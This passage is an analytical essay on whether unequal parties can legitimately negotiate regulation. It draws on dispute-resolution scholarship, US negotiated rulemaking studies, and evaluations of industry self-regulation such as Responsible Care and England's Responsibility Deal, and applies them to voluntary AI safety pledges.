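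Fiss's deepest objection to settlement rested on his view of what courts are for. He believed that judges should interpret the constitution and statutes and bring reality closer to the values in them, as well as resolve disputes. A court can't interpret the law in a case that the parties have withdrawn. Fiss wrote that settling a lawsuit over segregated schools might secure peace but not racial equality. Some of the harm from such a settlement falls on people who took no part in it.

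This falls short of a rule that only equals may negotiate. Fiss denied wanting to force anyone to litigate. He also doubted that courts could sort cases in advance into those fit for settlement and those needing a judgment, because relevant facts such as the parties' wealth are hard to identify at the start. He opposed the view, held by some supporters of settlement, that it is generally better than judgment. *Three Things To Be Against* (2010), a reply written for the article's twenty-fifth anniversary, describes enthusiasts for whom "settlement" is almost an unquestioned good and means much the same as "agreement."

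### Formality as protection

Fiss was mostly concerned with money, but prejudice can also weaken a negotiator. In *Fairness and Formality*, Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) reviewed social science research and concluded that ADR was likely to increase the risk of prejudiced behavior, especially toward people with little power. They argued that most people hold prejudices but also sincerely believe in equal treatment, and that the setting affects which one guides their conduct. A courtroom's robes, fixed order of speaking and rules of evidence remind everyone that public values apply, and a private conversation with few rules lacks these reminders.

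Delgado and colleagues argued that the danger of prejudice is greatest when a person of low status directly confronts a person or institution of high status, in private and over a personal matter. They suggested ways to reduce prejudice while keeping the speed and low cost of alternative dispute resolution, which they did not want to abolish.

Trina Grillo, a law professor who had worked as a mediator, found similar dangers in divorce. In *The Mediation Alternative* (1991), she examined California's requirement that parents who disagreed about custody try mediation before a judge would hear them. Mediators often discouraged anger and steered the conversation from past conduct to future arrangements, which can prevent a woman whose husband has treated her badly from explaining why she is owed something. In some counties, the mediator could also recommend an outcome to the judge if the parents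 failed to agree, so a parent who resisted the mediator's suggestions risked damaging her case. Grillo objected mainly to compulsion, and she thought mediation could work well for people who freely chose it.

Practitioners turned some of these concerns into rules about which disputes to accept. The *Model Standards of Practice for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2000) tell American mediators to make a reasonable effort to screen couples for domestic abuse before mediation begins. The US Agency for International Development, which paid for legal reform in many countries, warned more generally in its *Alternative Dispute Resolution Practitioners' Guide* (1998) that ADR does not work well where power is extremely unequal, because most ADR programs lack legal or procedural protections for the weaker party, and an agreement that looks voluntary may result from coercion.

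The guide's threshold was "extreme" imbalance, so it did not require the parties to be equal in power. It also described ADR as inappropriate for disputes with many parties if some of those affected do not take part, because the participants may shift costs onto them. This second warning applies even when the participants are evenly matched.

### Courts also favor the strong

Fiss's comparison favors courts partly because it sets actual settlements against courts at their most active. Galanter argued that ordinary American courts are passive, because they wait for someone to bring a claim and then leave each side to collect and present its own evidence. They are also overloaded, which causes delay and encourages everyone to settle. Passivity and overload both help the party with more money and experience.

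Galanter cited a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court which shows that a good rule may achieve little on its own. Michigan had given tenants new defenses, such as the landlord's failure to maintain the property. Tenants raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords obtained everything they asked for in 97%. The researchers thought that many more tenants had valid defenses. Tenants who negotiated might also have done badly, but court judgments did not protect tenants as Fiss's argument requires.

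Winning in court does not guarantee payment either. A survey of 195 people who had won claims in two Manhattan small-claims courts found that only half of those with a judgment collected their money, compared with 82% of those with a settlement. Part of this gap may exist because defendants who are willing to settle are probably also more willing to pay. The settlements may also have been for smaller sums. Fiss anticipated this argument for settlement and suggested that people keep to agreed terms more often because those terms require less of them.

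Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, made a similar objection to the argument from formality. Stereotypes can influence judges and jurors even when they follow formal rules, so Craver concluded that court is not clearly the better choice for women and minorities, and that well-prepared negotiators from these groups can obtain good terms. Some evidence also suggests that informality can weaken the advantages of experience. *Why the "Haves" do not necessarily come out ahead*, a study of a private British ombudsman scheme for customers' complaints against firms, tentatively proposes that repeat players find informal settings harder to exploit because the standards for decisions are so open-ended. However, a customer negotiating alone with a firm has no independent official, such as an ombudsman, to handle the complaint.

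### The case for letting unequals negotiate

Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer argued in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss had misunderstood what people want from a dispute. They agreed that a movement devoted to clearing court schedules deserved criticism, but denied that justice comes mainly from the state. Religious and local communities have long settled disputes by trying to repair the relationship between the parties, and regard this as justice in its own right. McThenia and Shaffer's argument is strongest when the parties share a community and expect to stay in it. It applies poorly to regulation, because a company and the people exposed to its products may have no relationship to repair.

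Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a founder of the modern study of dispute resolution, gave a defense of settlement that applies better to regulation. In *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway?* (1995), she wrote that the useful question is when, how and under what circumstances parties should settle. A court usually declares one side the winner and awards money, while parties who negotiate can agree on things a court could not order, such as an apology, a change in working practices or a continuing business relationship. She also objected that critics who value courts for the precedents they set may be asking particular litigants to bear the burden of providing a public benefit. For example, an injured worker may reasonably prefer a decent offer now to years as the plaintiff in a test case.

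In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser argued that divorcing couples negotiate with in mind what a judge would order if they failed to agree. The law therefore gives each spouse "bargaining endowments," even if the couple never goes to court. If a court would certainly award a mother half the couple's savings, she has no reason to accept less because her husband argues better. Legislators can therefore strengthen the weaker spouse's position without forbidding private agreements.

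How much protection this gives depends on how clear and usable the law is. Mnookin and Kornhauser pointed out that the cost of going to court and attitudes to risk also affect the result. It is hard to predict how a judge will decide custody according to "the best interests of the child", so a parent who dreads losing may give up money to avoid the risk. Mnookin and Kornhauser's argument, like Fiss's, implies that a party who can't afford to go to court gets little from a good law, but theirs also suggests a remedy that leaves negotiation in place.

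Research on diplomacy raises a different doubt about restricting negotiation to equals. *Power and Negotiation* (2000), edited by the political scientist William Zartman and the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin, compared international negotiations between states of very different strength, including Canada's free trade talks with the United States and Andorra's talks with the European Community. Zartman and Rubin concluded that unequal parties often reach agreement more easily than equals, although earlier laboratory experiments had suggested that equal power leads to better negotiations. Equals tend to spend effort defending their status, and each can block the other, so their talks may drag on or collapse.

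Weaker states in these cases still had some bargaining power. A small country can concentrate on an issue that matters enormously to it and only slightly to its larger neighbor, appeal to shared rules, or find allies. But these are selected cases, and an agreement between two parties isn't necessarily fair. Each state could also speak for itself and refuse a deal, while people who are affected by a negotiation but have no part in it can do neither.

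### A test in Albuquerque

Few studies have compared how weaker parties do in court and in mediation within the same system. Gary LaFree and Christine Rack did so in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes in Mediated and Adjudicated Civil Cases* (1996), which compared 312 small claims cases decided by a judge with 154 mediated ones in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They measured the share of the claimed amount that the claimant obtained.

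Claimants from ethnic minorities, most of them Hispanic, received a smaller share than white claimants, and minority respondents (the people being sued) tended to pay a larger share. Some of these differences arose because the groups were involved in different kinds of cases. After LaFree and Rack allowed for this, the clearest remaining disadvantage was for minority claimants in mediation, as Delgado and colleagues would have predicted. It disappeared when both mediators were from minorities. The results for women gave the critics much less support.

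The study is evidence that informality can hurt a weaker party, but not that it necessarily does, since the choice of mediators seems to have mattered a great deal. Dividing 154 cases by the ethnicity of the parties and the mediators also leaves small groups, in which a few unusual cases can change the result. And a mediation produces a measurable outcome only if the parties agree, so the two sets of cases may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe.

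The Albuquerque cases also differ greatly from a negotiation over industry rules. They were disputes over small sums between people who were both present, and the study measured ethnicity and gender, not wealth or experience. Its most useful lesson for negotiated regulation is that the people running a process can affect who gains from it, even if the parties' resources stay the same.

### Duress, bad fallbacks and exploitation

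Supporters of settlement rely on consent, so their case depends on when a weaker party's agreement counts. People say that someone "had no choice" in several different situations, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished in *Coercion* (1987) and *Exploitation* (1996).

In Wertheimer's account, as in the contract-law doctrine Epstein discussed, duress requires a wrongful threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint makes such a threat, because he proposes to leave his victim worse off than she has a right to be.

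Having no good alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an amputation can still give valid consent to it, because the surgeon isn't threatening to wrong her. Similarly, a government that accepts a weak pledge because its legislature is deadlocked has agreed without being coerced, but this does not show that the terms are good.

Exploitation can occur without duress, and it can leave both sides better off. In a 1903 English case, a tug master found a sailing ship drifting toward another vessel and demanded "£1,000 or no rope." The ship's master agreed. Both gained, since the ship was worth far more than the fee. The tug master had not caused the danger, but he used it to charge a price nobody would have paid in a calm harbor. The court refused to enforce the bargain and awarded him £200 instead.

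Wertheimer took seriously a puzzle in such cases. If the tug master had been free to sail past and had done so, the ship would have been worse off than it was with an expensive rope. It seems odd to condemn someone for helping on harsh terms but not for refusing to help at all. One response is that the law should not forbid every unfair deal, because a ban might leave the weaker party with nothing. The court instead allowed the tug to be paid for the rescue, but reduced the price to £200. It could do this because the tug had already done the work and £200 was enough to give other tugs a reason to help in future.

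The puzzle arises only if the stronger party is entitled to walk away. That condition is central to judging safety pledges. If a company may lawfully and rightly sell a product without a particular safeguard, its promise to add the safeguard benefits the public, even if the company gets a great deal in return. If the company already owes people that safeguard, the promise only delivers part of what it owes, and demanding concessions in return looks more like a threat, because the company is proposing to expose people to a danger it has no right to impose on them.

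Law may not settle which description is correct, particularly for a new technology. The White House accord asked companies to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities. Whether people see this as a real concession depends on whether they think any careful developer must do it anyway. Two people could therefore agree about every fact of the negotiation and still disagree about whether it was fair.

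These distinctions also apply when the firm is the weaker side. A firm that agrees because it fears a lawful regulation can still give valid consent, even though its fallback is bad. This reasoning does not extend to agreements that a government obtains through unlawful threats.

### Can officials consent for other people?

The person who signs a private settlement usually bears its consequences, but when officials accept a company's safety promises, the risk falls largely on others. A surgeon can't operate on a patient with only the neighbors' consent, so it might seem that officials can't accept a risk on the public's behalf either.

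Governments could do very little if everyone affected had to agree. A city that raises a speed limit exposes pedestrians to more danger without asking each of them. The decision is justified because the law gives the city this power and residents can vote against the people who used it. Officials who negotiate with companies need the same kind of justification. They act with authority, and calling that authority the public's "consent" overstates their position.

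Fiss doubted that even this authority was clear, and asked whether an attorney general should be able to bind separately elected officials or later attorneys general. In Birmingham, Alabama, the federal Civil Rights Division negotiated a settlement under which the city adopted an affirmative action policy. A court approved the settlement in 1981, but in 1984 the division announced that it would support white employees challenging the policy. In a New York case about an institution for people with intellectual disabilities, an appeals court would not hold the governor in contempt of a settlement after the legislature refused to fund the committee overseeing it.

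An agreement by one part of a government may give the public less than it seems to. A president's negotiators may accept a modest pledge because they expect later officials to enforce it, but those officials may have other priorities. The promises made to the company can be equally unreliable, but a company that gains a year without a law keeps that gain whatever happens next.

Some concessions are also harder to justify than others. An agreement that promises companies immunity from lawsuits takes a legal right from injured people, so it needs much clearer authority, normally from a legislature, than a pledge that leaves them free to sue. The White House accord is easier to justify on this count if, as Arnold & Porter suggested, courts could treat its safeguards as evidence of what a careful developer does.

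The authority that officials get from voters also applies only within their own country. An American company's model may be available in dozens of countries, where people cannot vote against the American officials who accepted its safeguards. For them, the agreement's legitimacy has to depend on its results or on whatever their own governments can add.

Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group, show how hard it is to replace consent with an assessment of results. A judge must approve the settlement of a class action, but can't find out whether hundreds of thousands of scattered people agree with it. Fiss wrote that judges therefore compare the settlement with the judgment they imagine a trial would have produced, although there has been no trial and both sides now want the settlement approved. Anyone who defends a pledge as nearly as good as a law has the same difficulty,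 because that law is hypothetical too.

### From lawsuits to regulation

Part of the critics' case applies directly to negotiations between states and firms. A large company can keep the same lawyers and engineers on a subject for years, while an official may deal with it only briefly, alongside many other subjects. The company also knows more about its own product. Fiss and Galanter described these advantages of stamina and information. Galanter also noted that people who negotiate for an organization may put their own careers before its goals, as when insurance staff take a large claim to trial because settling it would be risky for them. Officials who need an agreement to announce may instead settle when they shouldn't.

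Yet both scholars treat governments and large companies as roughly equal. In Galanter's classification, a regulator and the firms it regulates are both repeat players. Fiss's modern example of the two equal neighbors was the government and AT&T, then a giant telephone monopoly. Neither scholar was writing about frontier AI, and many governments are far weaker than the American one. But by their reasoning, the most worrying imbalance is between these experienced negotiators and everyone else. Members of the public affected by an AI system are one-shotters at best, and most never take part at all.

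A government also differs from an injured worker in that, with enough support in its legislature, it can change the law and so improve its position if negotiations fail, while the worker has to take the law as it is. A national government that negotiates from weakness may have chosen not to use this power, and forbidding it to negotiate would not make it more willing to legislate.

Review is weaker in regulation than in many lawsuits. When the American government settles an antitrust case, the Tunney Act of 1974 requires public notice and a judge's finding that the settlement is in the public interest. Fiss thought this standard gave judges almost no guidance. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting when the Supreme Court approved the AT&T settlement, doubted that any court could apply such a standard, since no formula weighs the benefits of a better settlement against the risk of losing the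 case. A voluntary pledge does not have to pass even this imperfect test, because there is usually no lawsuit and so no judge.

Lawsuits and negotiated regulation also differ in what happens without an agreement. If a plaintiff with a valid claim refuses to settle and can afford to continue, a court must eventually decide the case, so Fiss could compare settlement with judgment. A legislature has no duty to decide anything, so the value of refusing a firm's pledge depends on how likely a law is.

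A rule that only equals may negotiate would be a poor test of which deals are legitimate. It would permit a deal between a powerful government and a powerful company at the expense of people who had no part in the talks. It would also stop a small country from accepting useful safety commitments from a much richer company, even if the country kept its right to legislate and gave up nothing in return. Under the US Agency for International Development's warning about missing participants, the first deal would be objectionable and the second acceptable, provided that the people at risk in the small country had a say.

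## Does a formal negotiating procedure protect the weaker participants?

A government can write protections for weaker participants into the negotiating procedure instead of restricting negotiation to equals. American federal agencies have tried this since the 1980s through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency and the groups a rule will affect draft the rule together. Normally, an agency writes the draft itself, publishes it, considers written comments and issues a final rule, which people can challenge in court.

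### How negotiated rulemaking works

The lawyer Philip Harter designed much of the procedure. In *Negotiating Regulations* (1982), he argued that rulemaking had become slow, expensive and needlessly adversarial, and that the affected groups could produce better rules by bargaining directly over the text.

Harter did not expect a procedure to make up for every difference in power. He considered negotiation inappropriate if one party could get what it wanted without the others, because the weaker parties would then need the stricter safeguards of ordinary rulemaking. But he counted the ability to cause delay as a form of power. Environmentalists could hold up a uranium mine in Colorado, for example, by challenging the government's study of its environmental impact. The mining company expected to win but decided to negotiate anyway. Harter therefore did not require the parties to have equal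 power, only that none could safely ignore the others.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a version of his plan in *Procedures for Negotiating Proposed Regulations* (1982). Congress wrote many of its recommendations into the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. The process usually runs as follows:

1. A neutral convener talks to the groups that the rule would affect and advises the agency on whether negotiation could work and who should take part.
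2. The head of the agency decides whether negotiation is in the public interest. The act, in the copy that EPA (2015) provides, tells the agency head to consider whether there is a need for a rule, whether it would significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether a balanced committee is likely. The agency head must also consider whether the committee is likely to reach consensus within a fixed time.
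3. The agency announces its plans in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. People whom the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat if they think nobody on the committee represents them.
4. The committee, which includes an agency official, negotiates a draft. Consensus means that every interest on the committee accepts the result, unless the members agree on another definition.
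5. The agency publishes a proposed rule for comment, considers the replies and issues the final rule.

The agency can publish the committee's draft as its own proposal, but the act doesn't require it to (ACUS's guide, *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*). If the talks fail, the agency still has to decide what to do, and it must write a rule itself if a statute requires one.

ACUS recommended that no interest hold more than a third of the seats. To protect absent parties, it also wanted the convener to consider whether the participants might agree on a rule that raised prices or kept out new competitors.

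### Speed and lawsuits

Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits. Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations and completed 35 rules, about 0.07% of all final rules since 1983. They had abandoned 13 negotiations before reaching consensus, and 19 were still pending.

The 35 rules took an average of 835 days from the announcement to the final rule. Rules for drawbridges over the Chicago River took 179 days, while standards to protect farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528. An earlier study had found that four negotiated rules at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese included all 12 negotiated rules the EPA had completed, which raised their average to 1,013 days and removed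 most of the apparent difference.

Coglianese found that six of these 12 rules led to court challenges, compared with 26% of EPA rules overall and 35% of major ones.

Harter disputed this count, arguing that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates for some negotiations and had treated an abandoned one as complete. He calculated that negotiation cut the time by about 32%. He also pointed out that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed, so the lawsuits might have been a response to the agency's changes.

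The sample is too small to settle the argument. One party walked out of the farmworker talks, which never reached full consensus. Leaving out that rule would lower the EPA average from 1,013 to about 876 days. If each of the 12 rules had faced the same 35% risk of a court challenge as a major rule, there would still have been about a one in five chance that six or more would end up in court.

Both measures are also bad tests of whether negotiation protects weaker participants. Talks may end quickly because a poor group gives in, and a lawsuit may be the only way for such a group to defend itself.

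### What participants thought

Interviews with participants give more direct evidence. Jody Freeman and Laura Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, reported on a study that Langbein had carried out with Neil Kerwin. The researchers interviewed about 100 people who had taken part in eight negotiated EPA rules and about 50 who had taken part in six ordinary ones. They chose ordinary rules of similar age, subject and complexity. Participants rated several aspects of the rule and the process from −5 to +5:

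| Average rating | Ordinary rules | Negotiated rules |
|---|---|---|
| The process overall | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Benefits to the participant's organization | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Economic efficiency of the rule | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Quality of the scientific analysis | −0.4 | 1.6 |

Participants also learned more from negotiating. Nearly 20% of those in ordinary rulemaking said they had learned nothing new, and nobody in the negotiations gave that answer.

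Some of the difference in ratings may have other causes. The researchers interviewed EPA officials only about negotiated rules, and the officials rated the process more highly than any other group. But Freeman and Langbein reported that negotiated rules still did better after the analysis allowed for participants' affiliations. The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate. Compared with ordinary rules, the negotiated ones more often concerned how firms would comply and less often how strict the standard should be.

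The ratings are less encouraging about inequality. In the negotiations, 41% of environmental representatives and 33% of small-business representatives thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of other business participants. But Freeman and Langbein found the same gap in ordinary rulemaking. The share of participants who thought some party had too much influence was also similar, at 48% for negotiated rules and 44% for ordinary ones. They concluded that negotiation had not made the imbalance worse, but it doesn't appear to have removed it either.

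These are perceptions, and a group may overestimate its influence because it does not know what the others were prepared to concede. Langbein (2002), in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation*, argued that negotiation may make officials more responsive to the affected groups but is likely to favor the interests with greater resources.

Freeman and Langbein called the higher ratings a "legitimacy benefit," meaning that a rule was more acceptable to the people who helped make it. The ratings are little evidence of whether it was acceptable to anyone else. Freeman and Langbein knew of no study that had measured what outsiders thought, and they noted that the committees consistently had no one representing ordinary consumers or voters.

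### A deal or a legal duty?

In *Bargaining toward the New Millennium*, the law professor William Funk (1997) argued that negotiated rulemaking subverts the public interest, because a deal between the parties takes the place of the agency's legal duty. This objection applies however well matched the participants are. An agency is supposed to use the evidence to work out what a statute requires. In a negotiation, it becomes one of several parties looking for terms they can all accept.

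Suppose a statute requires the agency to set the lowest pollution limit that factories can afford, and the evidence supports a limit of 10. Companies, unions and environmental groups might agree on 15 in return for faster compliance. All of them may prefer this package, but the agency has not done what the law required. Fiss had made a similar complaint about settlements.

Freeman defended the process, arguing that participation and shared responsibility can make regulation more accountable. Officials already negotiate informally with interest groups when they write ordinary rules, and a formal committee brings some of this bargaining into the open. Participants who share responsibility for a rule may also have more reason to comply with it. The agency must still invite public comments, and courts give a negotiated rule no more deference than any other rule.

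Freeman and Langbein also looked for signs that the EPA had given up its responsibility. If it had, they reasoned, participants in negotiations would report more influence than participants in ordinary rulemaking. They found no significant difference overall. But this tests Funk's objection only indirectly, because people can't always tell whether a rule fulfills a statute, and an agency could neglect its duty equally in both processes.

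The courts have kept the final decision with the agency. In *USA Group Loan Services v. Riley* (1996), companies that serviced student loans claimed that an official had promised to adopt whatever consensus the negotiators reached. The appeals court refused to enforce the promise. Leaving the decision with the agency protects people outside the negotiations, but makes the agreement less valuable to a group that made concessions to get it. Judicial review protects outsiders only if someone sues, and the groups that accepted the deal have little reason to.

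### Which safeguards help?

Poorer participants clearly need funding. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260 and environmental groups were also near the low end. Spending varied so much within groups that these differences were not statistically significant, but other answers also suggest a need for funding. Environmental groups used about half of their available resources on a negotiation, compared with 26% for participants in general, and none of their representatives reported having all the information they needed.

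The 1990 act allows an agency to pay the expenses of committee members who could not otherwise take part. ACUS had justified such payments on the grounds that the committee does work the agency would normally do. Only 13% of participants reported receiving money from the EPA. Freeman and Langbein called for more financial and technical help, but the study did not test whether funding changed the rules that committees wrote. They also found that some poorer groups would have preferred ordinary rulemaking but feared that staying out of a negotiation would hurt their interests.

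A neutral convener should make it harder for an agency or a powerful company to choose convenient opponents. In the EPA study, 66% of participants in negotiations thought that everyone who should have been involved was, compared with 52% in ordinary rulemaking, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants had to press the agency for a seat, and the study did not isolate the effect of the convener's neutrality. Harter also mentioned an exception to the usual advice that mediators should be neutral: one environmental negotiation succeeded mainly because an important party that had refused earlier invitations agreed to join once it believed the mediator was biased.

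The consensus requirement gives every committee member a veto. About half of the participants in the EPA negotiations took consensus to mean unanimity, and another 36% took it to mean an outcome everyone could live with. In ordinary rulemaking, 45% of participants defined it as "what EPA wanted." Processes with stronger consensus requirements received better ratings, though this does not prove that the veto was the cause.

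A group that vetoes the committee's draft gets whatever rule the agency writes instead, so the veto offers little protection if the agency already favors the other side. In the summer of 2025, for example, the Department of Education's committee on loan forgiveness for public-service workers ended without consensus, and the department went on to issue its own rule. The department had also shaped negotiations in the 1990s by giving a committee draft rules at the outset. This can speed up the work, but it also shows participants what the department might do if they fail to agree.

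Public notices and open meetings let outsiders follow a negotiation, although ACUS would have allowed committees to close a meeting if this made consensus much more likely. But much of the bargaining happened in informal talks outside the meetings. When Kerwin and Langbein asked what these talks had achieved, only two of the 82 answers were that they had achieved nothing. More than nine in ten participants said that some results of the talks appeared in the rule. One participant believed that the EPA and the major interests had fixed the outcome before the formal negotiation began. A public record therefore makes it easier to criticize the text than to find out who conceded what.

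The comment period gives absent parties a chance to object, but it favors those who can keep following the rule. Half of the small-business participants had no further communication about the rule after the EPA published its proposal. Among all participants, only a quarter said communications at this stage had led to a change. People outside the committee may also learn what is at stake only after its members agree on a text. In November 2025, another Department of Education committee reached consensus on which graduate programs count as "professional" and so qualify for higher federal loan limits. Nursing organizations then protested because the definition left out nursing.

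The theoretical case that a formal procedure protects weaker participants is strongest when the agency can and will write a rule if the talks fail. This gives a firm a reason to make concessions, as in the models of bargaining under a threat of law. It can also help a group that has little money but a good claim under the statute, if the agency takes the claim seriously. The evidence is again indirect, because the EPA study did not compare negotiations where the agency was ready to act with those where it was not.

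### What a pledge between leaders lacks

A pledge that a president negotiates directly with company executives can omit all of these safeguards. No law required the White House to appoint a neutral convener for the AI accord, look for groups the accord might affect, help the poorer ones take part, hold open meetings, or invite comments on a draft. Each company could refuse to sign, but smaller developers and the public had no equivalent veto.

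Unlike the EU's code for general-purpose AI, the accord also had no statute behind it, and no agency had a duty to issue a rule if the companies refused.

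## Have industries kept the promises they made to avoid regulation?

Industries have often promised to restrain themselves when government regulation seemed possible. Researchers have closely studied four of these promises, made by American nuclear operators after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American chemical companies after the Bhopal disaster in 1984, European carmakers in 1998, and English food and alcohol companies in 2011.

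To judge an industry's promise, researchers have to check whether it was kept and estimate what would have happened without it. A company can keep a promise simply by doing what it would have done anyway. Even a broken promise can do some good, because getting halfway to a demanding target may be more than the company would otherwise have tried.

Studies of voluntary programs usually compare companies that joined with companies that did not, but the two groups often differ from the start. A heavy polluter may join because it needs the good publicity, and a clean company may join because the rules cost it nothing. Even a fair comparison does not account for the law that might have passed if the industry had promised nothing.

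### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even careful companies shared the blame for others' accidents. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care.

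Every member of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but didn't set performance targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outside check was required. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so for a failure to follow the codes.

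King and Lenox used companies' official reports of toxic releases, as Maxwell and colleagues had. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount predicted for a plant of its size and type. Their data covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members.

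This gap stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies. Their estimate then depended only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their releases more carefully. King and Lenox were confident only that joining had not made companies improve faster.

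Non-members, however, began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have shifted campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside the program. If so, it did some good by pushing non-members to improve, but that improvement makes the program look worse when members are compared with non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that members had chosen to join. They used the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants at once. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, gave the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the program's rules become cheaper for Dow to follow, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then becomes part of the program too, although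 nothing has changed there. If such plants release more or less pollution than similar plants elsewhere, membership is the likely reason. The method fails if what Dow learns in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

The published study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The earlier version covered fewer plants and found no average effect on pollution relative to a plant's size, apart from increases of 7–9% in some calculations for air pollution. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution at the average plant.

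The raw figures would have led to the opposite conclusion. During the 1990s, members cut their plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for other companies. A trade association could have honestly published those numbers as proof of success. But King and Lenox found that members started out dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and that dirtier companies tend to improve faster anyway.

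Accidents, rather than pollution, had prompted the program. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found, in a study of 2,963 plants, that membership reduced accidents. This may be because an accident immediately costs the plant's owner a great deal, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. A code that spreads good safety practice may work without penalties if companies already want to follow it.

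The pollution findings apply to Responsible Care before 2002, when it did not require certification by outside auditors. Researchers could study the program only because a separate law made plants disclose their releases. King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI safety pledges are an example, since AI risk has no agreed measure comparable to pounds of a toxic chemical.

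### Food and alcohol in England

England's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011 without a real threat of regulation. Rising rates of obesity and diet-related disease had increased the pressure for government action, but ministers preferred to work with companies. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation." Participants told researchers that they joined mainly because of their reputation and social responsibility policies, and less often to avoid regulation.

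The Deal consisted of about 40 pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Organizations chose which ones to sign, submitted a plan and reported on their own progress each year. By 2017, 776 organizations had joined.

*The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) reports that 16 of the 21 members of the group that oversaw the Deal represented major industries, and two came from non-governmental organizations. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats, including the chair, in the network that drafted the alcohol pledges. Six health organizations, including the British Medical Association, publicly withdrew before the launch because they thought the process put industry's interests first.

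The pledges were mostly to give people information, such as calorie counts and advice on drinking. Knai and colleagues reviewed the evidence on different interventions and found that information usually changes behavior very little. Higher prices and limits on marketing work better but threaten sales, and the food pledges included neither.

The evaluators read the signatories' plans and progress reports and judged whether each action would have happened without the Deal. They concluded that the Deal had probably brought about 11% of the actions on alcohol, 26% on food, 15% on physical activity and 7% on health at work. Interviews supported this, with one business participant guessing that 99% of what companies pledged would be "what people are doing, anyway."

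These percentages depend on how the evaluators treated doubtful cases. *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) classified 37% of the food actions as clearly under way already and another 37% as possibly under way. If all the doubtful actions were new, the Deal could have prompted up to 63% of the food actions. The evaluators also had no measurements from before the Deal, no comparable group outside it, and only the companies' own reports, many of which were vague or missing. But a company reporting on its own pledge has little reason to hide new work, so a large success is unlikely to have gone unreported.

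The pledge on trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, shows how a program can get credit for earlier work. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review by Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues (2025), reported that 91% of the 90 organizations in the pledge had removed these fats or begun to by the time the Deal started. In national surveys, the share of adults eating more trans fat than the World Health Organization recommends fell from 57% before the Deal to 2.5% afterward, but the later survey took place within a year of the launch, too soon for the Deal to have caused most of the change.

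Some of the companies also disliked the arrangement. Knai and colleagues found food businesses that would have preferred regulation, because a law would have bound competitors that had not signed the Deal. This is the free-riding problem from the models of bargaining with several firms, and the Deal did not penalize companies for staying out.

### Cars in Europe

Unlike the Responsibility Deal, the European car agreement had a numerical target and official data. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association agreed to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometer (g/km) by 2008. This was 25% below the 1995 average of 186 g/km, according to DieselNet's *EU*, an online guide to emission rules. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar agreements, and together the three groups accounted for about 90% of sales in the European Union. The Union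 wanted to reach 120 g/km eventually, and it could legislate if the industry fell short.

European governments collected figures on new cars under a monitoring scheme that the European Union set up in 2000. The agreement was weak because each association had to meet the target only as a group. ICCT, a nonprofit that researches clean transport, noted that the agreement had no binding way to divide the work among manufacturers. A company that sold heavier cars each year had no target of its own and could hope that others would make up the difference.

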